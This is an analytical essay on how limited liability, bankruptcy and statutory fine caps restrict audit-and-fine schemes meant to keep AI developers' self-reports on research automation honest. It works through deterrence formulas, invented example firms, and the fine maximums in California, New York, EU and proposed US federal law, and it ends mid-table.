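# Limited liability and bankruptcy as limits on penalties for misreporting AI research automation

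## How self-reports on AI research automation work and why a developer might falsify one

Limited liability and bankruptcy restrict how much money a government can take from a company that breaks a rule. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Bankruptcy is the legal procedure for dividing what a company has left when it cannot pay everyone. Both matter for AI governance because governments are beginning to rely on AI developers' own reports of risk, and an obvious way to keep these reports honest is an *audit-and-fine scheme*, in which a regulator checks some of the reports and fines any firm whose report it finds to be false. The fine deters false reports only if it is large enough, and the law, the firm's assets and the bankruptcy courts all limit it.

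Self-reports on *AI research automation* cover the share of a developer's own research and development that AI systems do, and the speed-up that results. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute worries that if AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can measure them or test safeguards against them.

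The share of research done by AI can change quickly. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic volunteered this kind of information. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also gave figures on its oversight of agents and its use of compute (the processing power that AI work consumes), and said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company.

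吕 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that Anthropic sorted its research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads 26% of the work. More than 90% reached at least the level below, where AI collaborates, and none reached full autonomy. More than 64% is therefore at the "collaborates" level, and Anthropic concedes that the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is subjective. A developer could change its headline figure substantially by interpreting the definitions differently, without saying anything a court would recognise as a lie.

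### What a developer can count and what it has to estimate

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking automation and its effects, and assesses how feasible, informative and commercially sensitive each one is. For a scheme with fines, the main question is whether an outsider could recompute the number from records the developer keeps anyway. The table sorts six of the metrics on that basis.

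| Metric | What an examiner could check | Where the developer's judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Logs of computing jobs | Which category each job belongs to |
| Capital share of research spending | Accounts and tax records | Little, though the figure is ambiguous |
| Human review of AI output | Samples of code changes, analyses and training logs | What counts as a review, and as a defect |
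| AI permission lists | Written rules on what AI may do without approval | Whether practice follows the rules |
| Researcher time | Output of time-tracking software | How to classify activities; thinking away from the screen |
| Staff surveys on productivity | The answers, but not their truth | Nearly everything |

Compute is probably the most useful of these. Developers already track it closely because it costs so much. Chan and colleagues would break it down into training, experiments, *internal inference* (running models for the developer's own staff and agents) and serving customers. If internal inference grows relative to the compute used to serve customers, AI is plausibly doing more of the research. Comparing the two helps distinguish automation from ordinary company growth.

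The capital share is simpler still:

capital share = (compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending) × 100

A developer that spends three times as much on research compute as on salaries and everything else has a capital share of 75%. An auditor could easily check this figure. But it could rise because the developer ran a bigger training run, or because chips became more expensive, with no change in who does the research. Even an accurate capital share may therefore be a poor measure of automation, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want developers to use the metrics in combination.

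An examiner can add up processor-hours of compute, but it is harder to decide whether a given job was an AI agent's own experiment or a researcher's. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) studied the related problem of verifying what share of a company's compute goes into making models more capable. They proposed that each company log every workload with details such as its processor-hours, its user and the model involved. They concluded that this basic method would not hold up against companies with a strong reason to cheat, and that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If something similar holds for automation, an "auditable" measure is one where an audit can detect a large lie but may miss a small one.

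Survey answers are a much weaker basis for a fine. Researchers may misjudge how much time AI saves them, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers may have reputational reasons to play down AI's role in big decisions, such as launching a training run. An examiner who doubts an answer has little evidence to check it against.

### The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Current US law requires little of this information. According to an August 2026 review by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models in internal use, but neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would add a requirement that developers periodically send the Department of Commerce confidential reports summarising their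 assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

The most detailed plan for reports on automation itself is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI announced it on 10 August 2026, after several AI cyber incidents (*Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, 2026). It was still a proposal in late October, when Defense One covered it (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026) and a federal task force was shaping the government's relations with developers. The plan is specific enough to serve as the model scheme here.

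It would cover the handful of companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework. For each of five areas of risk, including automated research, the framework would have to state how the developer evaluates the risk and at what thresholds it must respond. The framework would also have to set out the conditions for stopping development or deployment.

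The filings supplement the framework. ARI adapted them from the quarterly and event-driven reports that listed companies make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

- Every quarter the developer files figures on the automation of its research. These rest on auditable measures, such as the share of compute doing autonomous work in each category of research. The developer's own estimates, for instance of how many researcher-hours the AI work is equivalent to, act only as a supplement.
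- Within four business days of discovering a material change in automation, the developer files again, and reports any response under its safety framework that the change has activated.

Each filing also covers human review. The developer reports a sampling rate, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined, and a test of whether the oversight is meaningful. The test includes whether people can and do step in before AI output enters the wider research process, and whether the volume and speed of the output still allow a supervisor to assess each action properly. An examiner can check the sampling rate, but whether a supervisor had enough time and information is a judgement on which honest people might disagree.

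The filings are confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. If a filing warrants a closer look, the regulator can examine the developer directly or hire an accredited *independent verifier*, an outside organisation that examines a developer's safety practices or claims, and give it access to the developer's internal records. Under other parts of the blueprint, incident reports and whistleblowers can also trigger a *for-cause examination*, one prompted by specific grounds for suspicion rather than scheduled in advance.

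A developer faces penalties if it knowingly makes false statements or fails to keep the required records. Without the record-keeping penalty, a developer could defeat any examination by deleting its logs. ARI protects a developer that finds and corrects its own filing errors in good faith, and no developer would pay a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. The blueprint doesn't specify penalty amounts, and a later section covers the amounts in existing law.

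In keeping with the word "knowingly," *false report* from here on means a statement to a regulator about research automation or its risks that the developer knows is untrue or misleading. If a developer's software mislabels a month of agent experiments as customer service and the developer files the resulting number in good faith, the number is wrong but the report is not false in this sense. If a manager notices the mistake and files the same number next quarter because it looks better, that second report is false. The regulator therefore has to prove what people at the company knew, which is harder than proving that a number was wrong.

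IFP favours wide publication of automation figures but recommends against a legal duty to publish them, and would limit mandatory public disclosure to matters such as risk management and incidents. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations argued more generally that voluntary openness reveals only what companies allow, so audits should be mandatory and independent. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because ARI's filings would go mostly to the government rather than the public. Still, an audit-and-fine scheme needs a duty to report, because a developer that may stay silent about an awkward quarter has little need to lie about it.

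### Why a false figure could pay

The most direct reason to falsify a report is to stay under a threshold. Under the ARI blueprint, an honest filing cannot by itself bring a fine, but it can have other consequences. It may show that the developer has reached a point at which its own framework requires new safeguards or a halt. Findings from an examination can lead to heavier reporting duties. In an extreme case, senior officials could order a temporary stop to development, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A developer close to one of these thresholds could therefore gain from reporting a lower number, despite the protection for truthful disclosure.

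Proposals to slow AI development would make self-reports more consequential. IFP suggests thresholds for risky kinds of automated research; crossing one would prompt the government to consider steering computing power and staff towards safety work, public resilience and wider use of existing AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. The limits would rest partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model compresses text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf, published the company's own loss curve and noted that developers rarely share this kind of data. Under such limits, a company's own measurement would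 help decide whether it may continue, which gives it a reason to misreport the result.

A second motive for falsifying a report is to keep commercial secrets. A breakdown of compute would show rivals how large a developer's resources are and how productively it uses them, and Chan and colleagues rate that metric as highly sensitive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Openly redacting evidence is different from filing a false report, but it shows how much a developer may value keeping such facts private. ARI's confidentiality rules should weaken this motive, though they may not reassure a developer that expects leaks or distrusts the verifier.

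A developer that is raising money might instead want to look more automated than it is. 吕 quotes Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, as calling self-improving AI a core part of the investment case for spending on AI infrastructure. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, OReilly and colleagues (2025) urged the SEC to take enforcement action against this kind of overstatement, known as "AI-washing". A developer with both motives could give investors a high figure and the regulator a low one, though this would be risky because an examiner could compare the two.

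The argument so far rests on incentives. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, but they cite no case of it. The following sections deal with understatement because understating automation, unlike overstating it, would leave a regulator unaware of a danger.

### Limited liability, and the difference between a fine and damages

Suppose a company with assets worth 10 is ordered to pay 100. It can pay at most 10. The shareholders lose the value of their shares, but limited liability protects their houses and savings, so the other 90 goes unpaid. Such a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning it cannot pay in full what a court or regulator could order, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would make no difference to the owners. If they think there is an even chance of the penalty,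 they expect to lose 5, while a company that could pay in full would expect to lose 50.

Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on its assets relative to the bill, so the term doesn't apply only to poor companies. The same firm could pay a bill for 8 in full and has a strong incentive to avoid one. Even a very large AI developer is judgment-proof if the bill is large enough.

A developer could owe two kinds of payment, which discussions of AI liability easily confuse. A *fine for a false report* is due once the regulator finds and proves the falsehood, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer may still have customers and cash at that point. *Damages for harm* are due after a disaster, go to the victims, and depend on how much harm was done. By then the developer may have lost its reputation and its customers, so there could be much less to collect when the amount owed is largest.

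A developer can owe a fine for misreporting without owing damages for a catastrophe, and vice versa. If it understates its automation and an examiner later proves it, the developer owes the fine even if no harm has occurred. If it reports truthfully and one of its models later causes a catastrophe, it may owe enormous damages but no fine. It can also owe both, since compliance with the ARI blueprint would give no immunity from claims under state law. The fine is what matters for designing a reporting scheme, and it has to be set according to what the developer stood to gain from the false report. That gain may be far smaller than the harm from a catastrophe, so a company that could never pay for a catastrophe might still be able to pay a fine large enough to keep its reports honest.

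## Calculating the fine needed to deter a false report

The *gain from misreporting*, g, is what a developer expects to earn or save by filing a false report instead of a true one. It might be the revenue from six months of research that would have been halted if the developer had reported honestly. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that the regulator audits the false report, finds it false and penalises the developer. All three have to happen, so p can be well below the share of reports the regulator audits.

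If the fine is F, a developer that lies expects to lose p × F. A developer that weighs only expected money has no reason to lie when

p × F ≥ g

Dividing by p gives the *required fine*, the smallest one that makes the lie unprofitable:

F ≥ g/p

If a lie gains a firm $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of ending in a penalty, the fine needed to deter it is $4 million, the gain divided by the probability of a penalty (g/p). A fine of $1 million would work only if detection were certain. Otherwise the firm would sometimes keep its gain and would come out ahead on average. At exactly g/p, the firm is indifferent between lying and reporting truthfully, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, adopt the convention that it then obeys the law.

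No government can collect more than the firm has. Write W for the firm's *collectable assets*, the most that anyone can in practice take from it when the penalty falls due. A fine that is both large enough and payable exists only if g/p ≤ W, which means

p ≥ g/W

The ratio g/W is the lowest detection probability at which fines can deter a false report. Below it, the firm will lie however large a fine the law sets. Polinsky and Shavell's model also limits the fine to the offender's wealth. When that wealth is too small, the best available fine is everything the offender owns, and it still deters too little.

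These formulas leave the gain out of what the offender can pay. If the gain were cash that the regulator could also seize, the ceiling would be W + g and the minimum probability would be g/(W + g). But a developer would probably have spent the money on chips by then, or would hold its gain as a lead over rivals, so W is the safer figure to use.

### Three invented developers

The rest of the calculations use three imaginary companies. Developer A is part of a conglomerate, B is a large stand-alone laboratory, and C is a small one. A false report by any of them has a one-in-five chance of ending in a penalty (p = 0.2).

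| Developer | Collectable assets (W) | Gain (g) | Required fine (g/p) | Fine as a share of W | Lowest workable p (g/W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 trillion | $20 billion | $100 billion | 3% | 0.7% |
| B | $500 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | 20% | 4% |
| C | $5 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | 200% | 40% |

Only C cannot pay the fine needed to deter it, which makes it judgment-proof. Its expected loss is at most 0.2 × $5 billion, or $1 billion, half of what it gains by lying. To deter C, the regulator would have to double the detection probability to 40% or use something other than a fine.

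A and B need the same fine, although A is six times as rich. For a firm that weighs only expected money, wealth matters only because it limits how much the firm can pay. C cannot pay the required fine because its gain is too large relative to its assets. If C stood to gain only $500 million, the required fine would be $2.5 billion, which C could pay.

### Becker's case for large fines and few audits

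Audits cost money, while a fine mostly moves money from the firm to the government. This is a reason to audit very rarely and set very large fines. The standard version of the argument is in Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, halving p and doubling F leaves their behaviour unchanged and saves half the cost of catching them. Becker concluded that for such offenders society would lose least with p close to zero and F correspondingly high.

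For developer B, a higher fine can make up for fewer audits only up to a point. The required fine is $100 billion at a detection probability of 20%, $200 billion at 10% and $500 billion at 4%. A $500 billion fine would take everything B has, so any further cut in audits makes lying profitable. A reaches its limit at a much lower detection probability, about 1 in 150, and C is already past its limit. The savings that Becker described therefore stop when the detection probability falls to g/W, and there may be none for a small firm with a lot to gain.

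A regulator that oversees all three developers must also account for their different levels of wealth. According to *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991), the best fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest offenders, and possibly lower than the wealth of most of them. The three developers illustrate a possible reason. Suppose the regulator threatened to take A's entire $3 trillion and cut the chance of detection to 0.7%, the minimum needed to keep A honest. C, which can lose at most $5 billion, would then expect to lose only about $33 million from a false report worth $2 billion.

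One reason Becker gave for stopping short of the maximum is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. He noted that the law in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England prescribed death for some lesser crimes, but the authorities seldom carried it out. In the terms used here, p may fall as F rises. If tripling B's fine to $300 billion made courts reluctant enough to cut p from 20% to 5%, the expected penalty would fall from $20 billion to $15 billion, and a lie that had not been worth telling would become profitable.

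An enormous flat fine also gives a firm no reason to prefer a small lie to a large one. If B loses everything for any false report, it risks no more by hiding all of its automation than by hiding a tenth of it. This missing incentive is called *marginal deterrence*, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, recommend preserving it by making penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence. They reach a similar conclusion for inspections that can uncover several kinds of offence at once. An examiner who opens a developer's compute logs to check one figure will also notice mislabelled jobs and missing records, so the maximum penalty should be reserved for the most serious of these offences.

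### Which reports to audit

So far p has been the same for every report. In practice a regulator can choose which reports to check, and economists have studied that choice since the 1980s.

*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) considers a regulator that sets a firm's prices according to costs that only the firm knows, which gives the firm a reason to exaggerate them. In a simplified version, a firm that sells Q units and claims a unit cost of c′ when the true cost is c gains (c′ − c) × Q. A firm with costs of $8 that claims $10 and sells a million units gains $2 million. Under the best policy, the regulator audits when the firm reports high costs, and orders a refund to consumers if the actual costs turn out lower than the report implied. It doesn't audit low-cost reports, because a firm gains nothing by understating its costs. For research automation,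 the suspicious report is the low one, because a low figure keeps a developer under a threshold.

If the law caps the penalty, a price regulator can instead change the terms it gives to high-cost firms so that a low-cost firm gains less by posing as one. An AI regulator could similarly lower g. If an honest report led to a three-month pause instead of a six-month one, and this halved B's gain from lying, the required fine would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion. But a shorter pause may do less for safety.

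Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, build the ceiling on penalties into the model from the start. Their story, borrowed from a Kurosawa film, has brigands demanding tribute from a village whose wealth they don't know. They can plunder the village to find out, but plundering is costly. A village with wealth x that reports y owes a tribute t(y) and faces an audit with probability p(y). The brigands can never take more than x, so the worst they can do to a liar is take everything. A liar therefore keeps x − t(y) if no audit comes and nothing if one does, and the village tells the truth if

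what it keeps by being honest ≥ (1 − p(y)) × (x − t(y))

for every false report y whose tribute it could afford.

In the worked example, a village owns 1, 2 or 3 units and an audit costs 1 unit. The scheme that raises the most revenue audits a report of 1 with probability 3/5, a report of 2 with probability 1/5 and a report of 3 never. A village with 3 units pays 2.2 if it is honest and keeps 0.8. It also expects to keep 0.8 if it lies, because reporting 2 gives it a 4/5 chance of keeping 1 unit and reporting 1 gives it a 2/5 chance of keeping 2 units. The village therefore gains nothing by lying, and the brigands achieve this without auditing every report.

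The village that honestly reports 2 units owes both, but if the brigands audit it and find that it told the truth, they take nothing. Such rewards are a general feature of efficient schemes with bounded penalties. When the auditor can't punish liars any harder, it can still make honesty more attractive by rewarding it. Rewarding developer C this way would be expensive. Suppose the regulator audits one report in five, and audits are always accurate. C's lie nets $1 billion on average even if the regulator takes everything C has, so an audited honest report would have to earn C a reward of $5 billion. The government would pay an average of $1 billion for each honest filing.

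Border and Sobel also assume that the auditor can commit to its plan, which is hard. If the scheme works, everyone tells the truth and every audit finds nothing, so the audits look like a waste of money. But if the auditor stops auditing, people will start to lie. Border and Sobel suggest that the brigands could make their promises credible by swearing oaths to a vindictive god, or by creating a bureaucracy whose staff have their own reasons to stick to the schedule. An AI regulator would have to rely on the bureaucracy, and to defend its audit budget after several years of clean results.

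A more recent model, by Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, has many agents reporting at once, such as applicants for a means-tested benefit. An agent of true type i that reports type k receives pay(k), faces an audit with probability p(k), and loses pen(k) if the audit exposes the lie. Honesty is at least as good as this lie when

p(k) ≥ (pay(k) − pay(i)) / pen(k)

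This is the condition p ≥ g/F again, with the gain g written as the difference between two payments. Das and colleagues add the assumption that when several patterns of reporting are stable, the agents settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

They prove that even then, a larger penalty never hurts the auditor. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve the audit probability, which saves money without changing any agent's incentives. This is essentially Becker's argument, and it works only if the offender actually pays the penalty. If the legislature doubled C's nominal fine from $5 billion to $10 billion, C would still pay at most $5 billion, so a regulator that halved its audits in response would cut C's expected loss from $1 billion to $500 million.

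Das and colleagues also assume that pen(k) is at least as large as pay(k), so an agent that knew an audit was coming would never lie. Even C satisfies this assumption, since it would lose $5 billion to gain $2 billion. A firm with $1 billion of assets and the same gain would not, and it would lie even if detection were certain.

Their results for a fixed number of audits may matter more to a regulator with a small staff. Each additional suspicious report then lowers the chance that the auditor checks any particular one, so lying becomes safer as more firms do it. If the number of audits per agent is no greater than the extra gain divided by the penalty, it is stable for everybody to lie. For ten laboratories like C that can each report either "high" or "low" automation, the extra gain divided by the penalty is 2/5. With four audits or fewer, all ten could therefore file false reports and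 none would do better by turning honest. The model assumes a very large population, so it fits ten laboratories only roughly.

Some real penalties scale with the offender's gain. Das and colleagues mention that China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. If turnover were all gain, a fine of five times turnover would be enough to deter a violation at a detection probability of 20%, the figure for the three developers. Virginia, by contrast, charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus a fee of up to $100. That fixed fee can deter someone from evading a $5 toll, but it would be negligible next to a gain of $20 billion.

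### Fines based on gain and fines based on harm

Economists more often base the fine on harm. If an act does harm h and the offender is fined with probability p, the standard recommendation, which Polinsky and Shavell trace back to Jeremy Bentham, is a fine of h/p. The offender then expects to pay h, and goes ahead only if it gains more from the act than others lose. This makes sense for a factory deciding whether to discharge a pollutant or haul it to a disposal site, because hauling can occasionally cost more than the harm from the pollution. But a regulator wants to deter all false reports, even those that would benefit the offender more than they harm others, so the expected fine only has to exceed the offender's gain.

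A harm-based fine can be much larger than the fine needed for deterrence. Suppose B's false report adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, and a harm-based fine would be $500 billion, all that B has. If the report added two percentage points, the fine would be $1 trillion, which B could not pay. But a fine of $100 billion, a fifth of B's assets, would be enough to deter B from filing a false report, so it would be wrong to conclude from the harm-based figure that fines are useless against B.

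A fine for a false report can also be smaller because it applies whether or not a disaster follows. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it only if the tank ruptures. The fine for using the tank can be smaller because most substandard tanks never rupture, so the expected harm is less than the harm from an actual spill. They count the smaller fine as an advantage when offenders have limited assets.

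A gain-based fine is weak because the regulator has to estimate g, which the developer knows better. If the regulator puts B's gain at $20 billion and it is really $25 billion, a $100 billion fine costs B only $20 billion on average, so B still profits from lying. A $150 billion fine would offset any gain up to $30 billion. A large potential harm is a good reason to add such a margin, since the public loses far more from a fine that is slightly too small than from one slightly too big.

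Harm matters directly in two situations. One is when the government wants the developer to weigh the danger itself, for example in deciding how much to spend on safeguards. Shavell's model of care, discussed later, covers this case. The other is when the gain approaches the value of the firm. If an honest report would end B's most important project, g might be $150 billion and the required fine $750 billion, more than B has. B would lie unless the detection probability were at least 30%. As g approaches W, the required probability approaches 100%, and a fine alone can no longer deter a false report. How much a government should then spend on stronger measures depends on the harm it is trying to prevent.

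### Risk and reputation

The required fine is correct for a firm that treats a one-in-five chance of losing $100 billion the same as a certain loss of $20 billion. Many firms would not. If the owners value money on a logarithmic scale, so that each halving of their wealth hurts equally, the required fine for B falls from $100 billion to about $93 billion. For C it falls by a much larger proportion, from $10 billion to $5.7 billion, because the penalty is so large relative to what C owns, but C still can't pay it.

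Limited liability has the opposite effect, because owners whose losses are capped can behave like risk-lovers. Becker showed that raising the probability of punishment deters risk-lovers more than raising its severity by the same percentage. C is an extreme case, because raising its fine above $5 billion adds nothing to its expected loss, while raising p by a tenth increases that loss by a tenth. Becker also cited early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the length of the sentence. Those studies covered crimes such as burglary and car theft in the 1960s, so they are weak evidence about the boards of AI companies.

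A firm caught lying may also lose customers, staff and the regulator's trust. If these losses cost it r, the condition becomes p × (F + r) ≥ g, and the fine can be smaller by r. With r at $30 billion, B's required fine would be $70 billion. The loss of reputation might even deter C. Suppose C's shares are worth $12 billion, but a regulator could collect only $5 billion because the rest reflects investors' hopes of future profits. If exposure would destroy the company, the owners risk losing $12 billion. Their average loss from lying would be $2.4 billion, which is more than the $2 billion they would gain.

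Reputational damage may not be a reliable deterrent. A finding of misreporting harms a developer's reputation only if it becomes public, and the filings in ARI's blueprint would be mostly confidential. Exposing a developer that understated its automation would also show that it is further ahead technically than people thought, which some investors might regard as good news.

### Mistaken findings

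A regulator will sometimes penalise an honest developer. An examiner might find a mislabelled batch of computing jobs and conclude, wrongly, that someone at the company knew about it. If this happens to an honest firm with probability q, honesty carries an expected cost too, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × F ≥ g, hence F ≥ g/(p − q)

If a liar has a 20% chance of being fined (p) and an honest firm has a 5% chance (q), B's required fine rises from $100 billion to $133 billion. Polinsky and Shavell derive the same effect in slightly different notation. Both kinds of error weaken deterrence, because missing a liar lowers the expected fine for lying and penalising an honest firm raises the expected fine for honesty. An honest B would now expect to lose about $6.7 billion each time it filed. A larger fine increases this burden unless the regulator also audits less. Firms facing this risk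 may take excessive precautions or avoid the activity altogether. B, for example, could rationally spend a billion dollars on lawyers and record-keeping.

In the model by Das and colleagues, an honest agent never pays a penalty, which is partly why a larger penalty can do no harm there. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), by contrast, allow for uncertain evidence in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. In their model, an AI provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on test results, up to a fixed maximum. The regulator wants providers that break the rules to expect a loss and stay out, and providers that follow them to expect a profit, even though any finite test can misjudge either. Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can achieve both only if every random mixture of rule-breaking behaviour also counts as rule-breaking.

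Rules with several separate limits often fail this test. Suppose a regulator limits both the share of compute that runs autonomous research and the share of AI output that no person reviews, and judges each by its quarterly average. A developer could break the first limit in one month and the second in the next, and still meet both over the quarter. No schedule of rewards and penalties based on those averages could prevent this without also penalizing some developers that had followed the rules throughout. The theorem concerns whether a developer complied with a threshold, not what anyone knew, so it is more useful for writing reporting rules than for proving that someone lied.

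### A race in which delay looks fatal

The $20 billion gain assumes that an honest report would cost B some revenue but that B would otherwise carry on as before. B's executives might instead believe that a six-month pause would let a rival take the whole market, in which case the gain from lying would be most of what the company is worth. If they put that gain at $400 billion, the required fine is $2 trillion, four times B's assets. For a fine B could pay to deter the lie, the regulator would need at least an 80% chance of detecting it.

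Delay raises the fine needed. If a penalty arrives three years after the false report and B discounts future money at 15% a year, a $100 billion fine is worth about $66 billion to B on the day of filing. To deter B as much as an immediate $100 billion fine, the delayed fine would have to be about $152 billion, even though the gain from lying is still $20 billion. A firm in a race may also reason that it will have little left to collect if it loses and can easily afford the fine if it wins.

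If A had the same beliefs and the same gain of $400 billion, the fine needed to deter it would also be $2 trillion, but A could pay because it has $3 trillion of collectable assets.

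## Comparing the required fine with what the law allows

Developer A could pay a $2 trillion fine, but no legislature has authorised one. Laws on AI reporting usually set a maximum fine, and a firm cannot lose more than that maximum however rich it is. If M is the legal maximum and W is the firm's collectable assets, a fine can deter a false report only when

p ≥ g ÷ (the smaller of M and W)

The previous section assumed that W was smaller than M. Under the main laws and bills of late 2026, M is smaller than W for all three invented developers.

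### Who must report, and what counts as false

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York opened a registration portal under its RAISE Act on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027.

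Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models. The last regime in the table, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a bill. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing a first draft, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

| Law or bill | Who must report | False statements covered | State of mind | Maximum fine | Who enforces |
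|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the fines apply to those with annual revenue over $500 million | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about following the developer's own safety framework | No proof of knowledge needed; reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
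| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Similar to California | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's information requests | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
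| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger spenders | Inaccurate statements or false impressions in the report published with a new model | Knowledge; reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |

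SB 315 has the same basic parts as the other two state laws, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The table and the calculations below leave out SB 315.

One federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would work differently. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 September 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to set enforceable standards. Developers that did not comply could face fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. How well these fines would deter false reports depends largely on whether the board's standards covered such reports. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October. Schatz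 also co-sponsored a different bill, announced on 24 September, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

These regimes are too new to offer much evidence on how regulators will use fines. Congress has not passed the federal proposals, and the Illinois law has not taken effect. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 1 September, when it sent more than 30 AI companies information requests about safety, security and copyright. If these are formal requests under the Act, a company that gives a misleading answer already risks a fine. SB 53 has been in force longest, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, described California in November as at the beginning of implementation.

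### False figures that the clauses miss

None of these laws requires the quarterly automation figures in ARI's blueprint, so a regulator would have to penalize a false figure under a clause written for something else. California's clause covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance with its framework. A developer that told the state "AI does 10% of our research" when the true share was 40% could argue that the statement was about productivity. The state would have a stronger case if the developer's framework required new safeguards at 30%, because the false figure would then conceal a failure to comply.

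The FRONTIER Act bans false statements only in the public report that accompanies a new or substantially modified model. The ban does not cover the confidential summary of internal-use risks, which large developers would normally file every three months and which is the closest the Act comes to a report on research automation. A government lawyer could argue that a false summary fails to meet the duty to submit one, but a developer could reasonably reply that Congress wrote a ban on false statements and did not apply it to the summaries. The drafters could close this gap by adding a few words to extend the ban.

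Another clause sets a fine of $10,000 a day for false information in a developer's registration, such as its name, address and owners. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also describes a ban on material misrepresentations in the bill's section on independent verifiers. That ban appears to concern the verifiers' own reports and opinions.

The gap matters more because the FRONTIER Act would bar states from regulating the same subjects, a provision its sponsors aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. California's SB 53 also requires confidential summaries of internal-use assessments, and its false-statement clause isn't tied to a particular document. If the FRONTIER Act displaced SB 53 as written, the maximum fine would rise, but a lie that California can now punish might no longer carry a fine.

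The required state of mind affects how hard a violation is to prove. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the government to show that the developer knew its statement was inaccurate. California can act without proving knowledge, and the developer's defence fails if its belief was sincere but unreasonable. The EU standard also covers negligence. A manager who signed an automation figure without asking where it came from might be liable in California or Europe but not under the federal bill.

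An easier standard raises the detection probability, p. If p rose from 20% to 30%, developer B's required fine would fall from $100 billion to about $67 billion. An easier standard would also expose more honest firms to fines for mistakes, which is a problem if the fines are large.

### What the maximum fines can deter

If the chance of detection is 20%, a fine deters misreporting that would gain a developer up to a fifth of the fine. The next table applies this to the legal maximums. The daily fines are totals for a single violation that lasts a full year, and the EU figure is for a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion.

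| Maximum fine | Amount | Largest gain it deters at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
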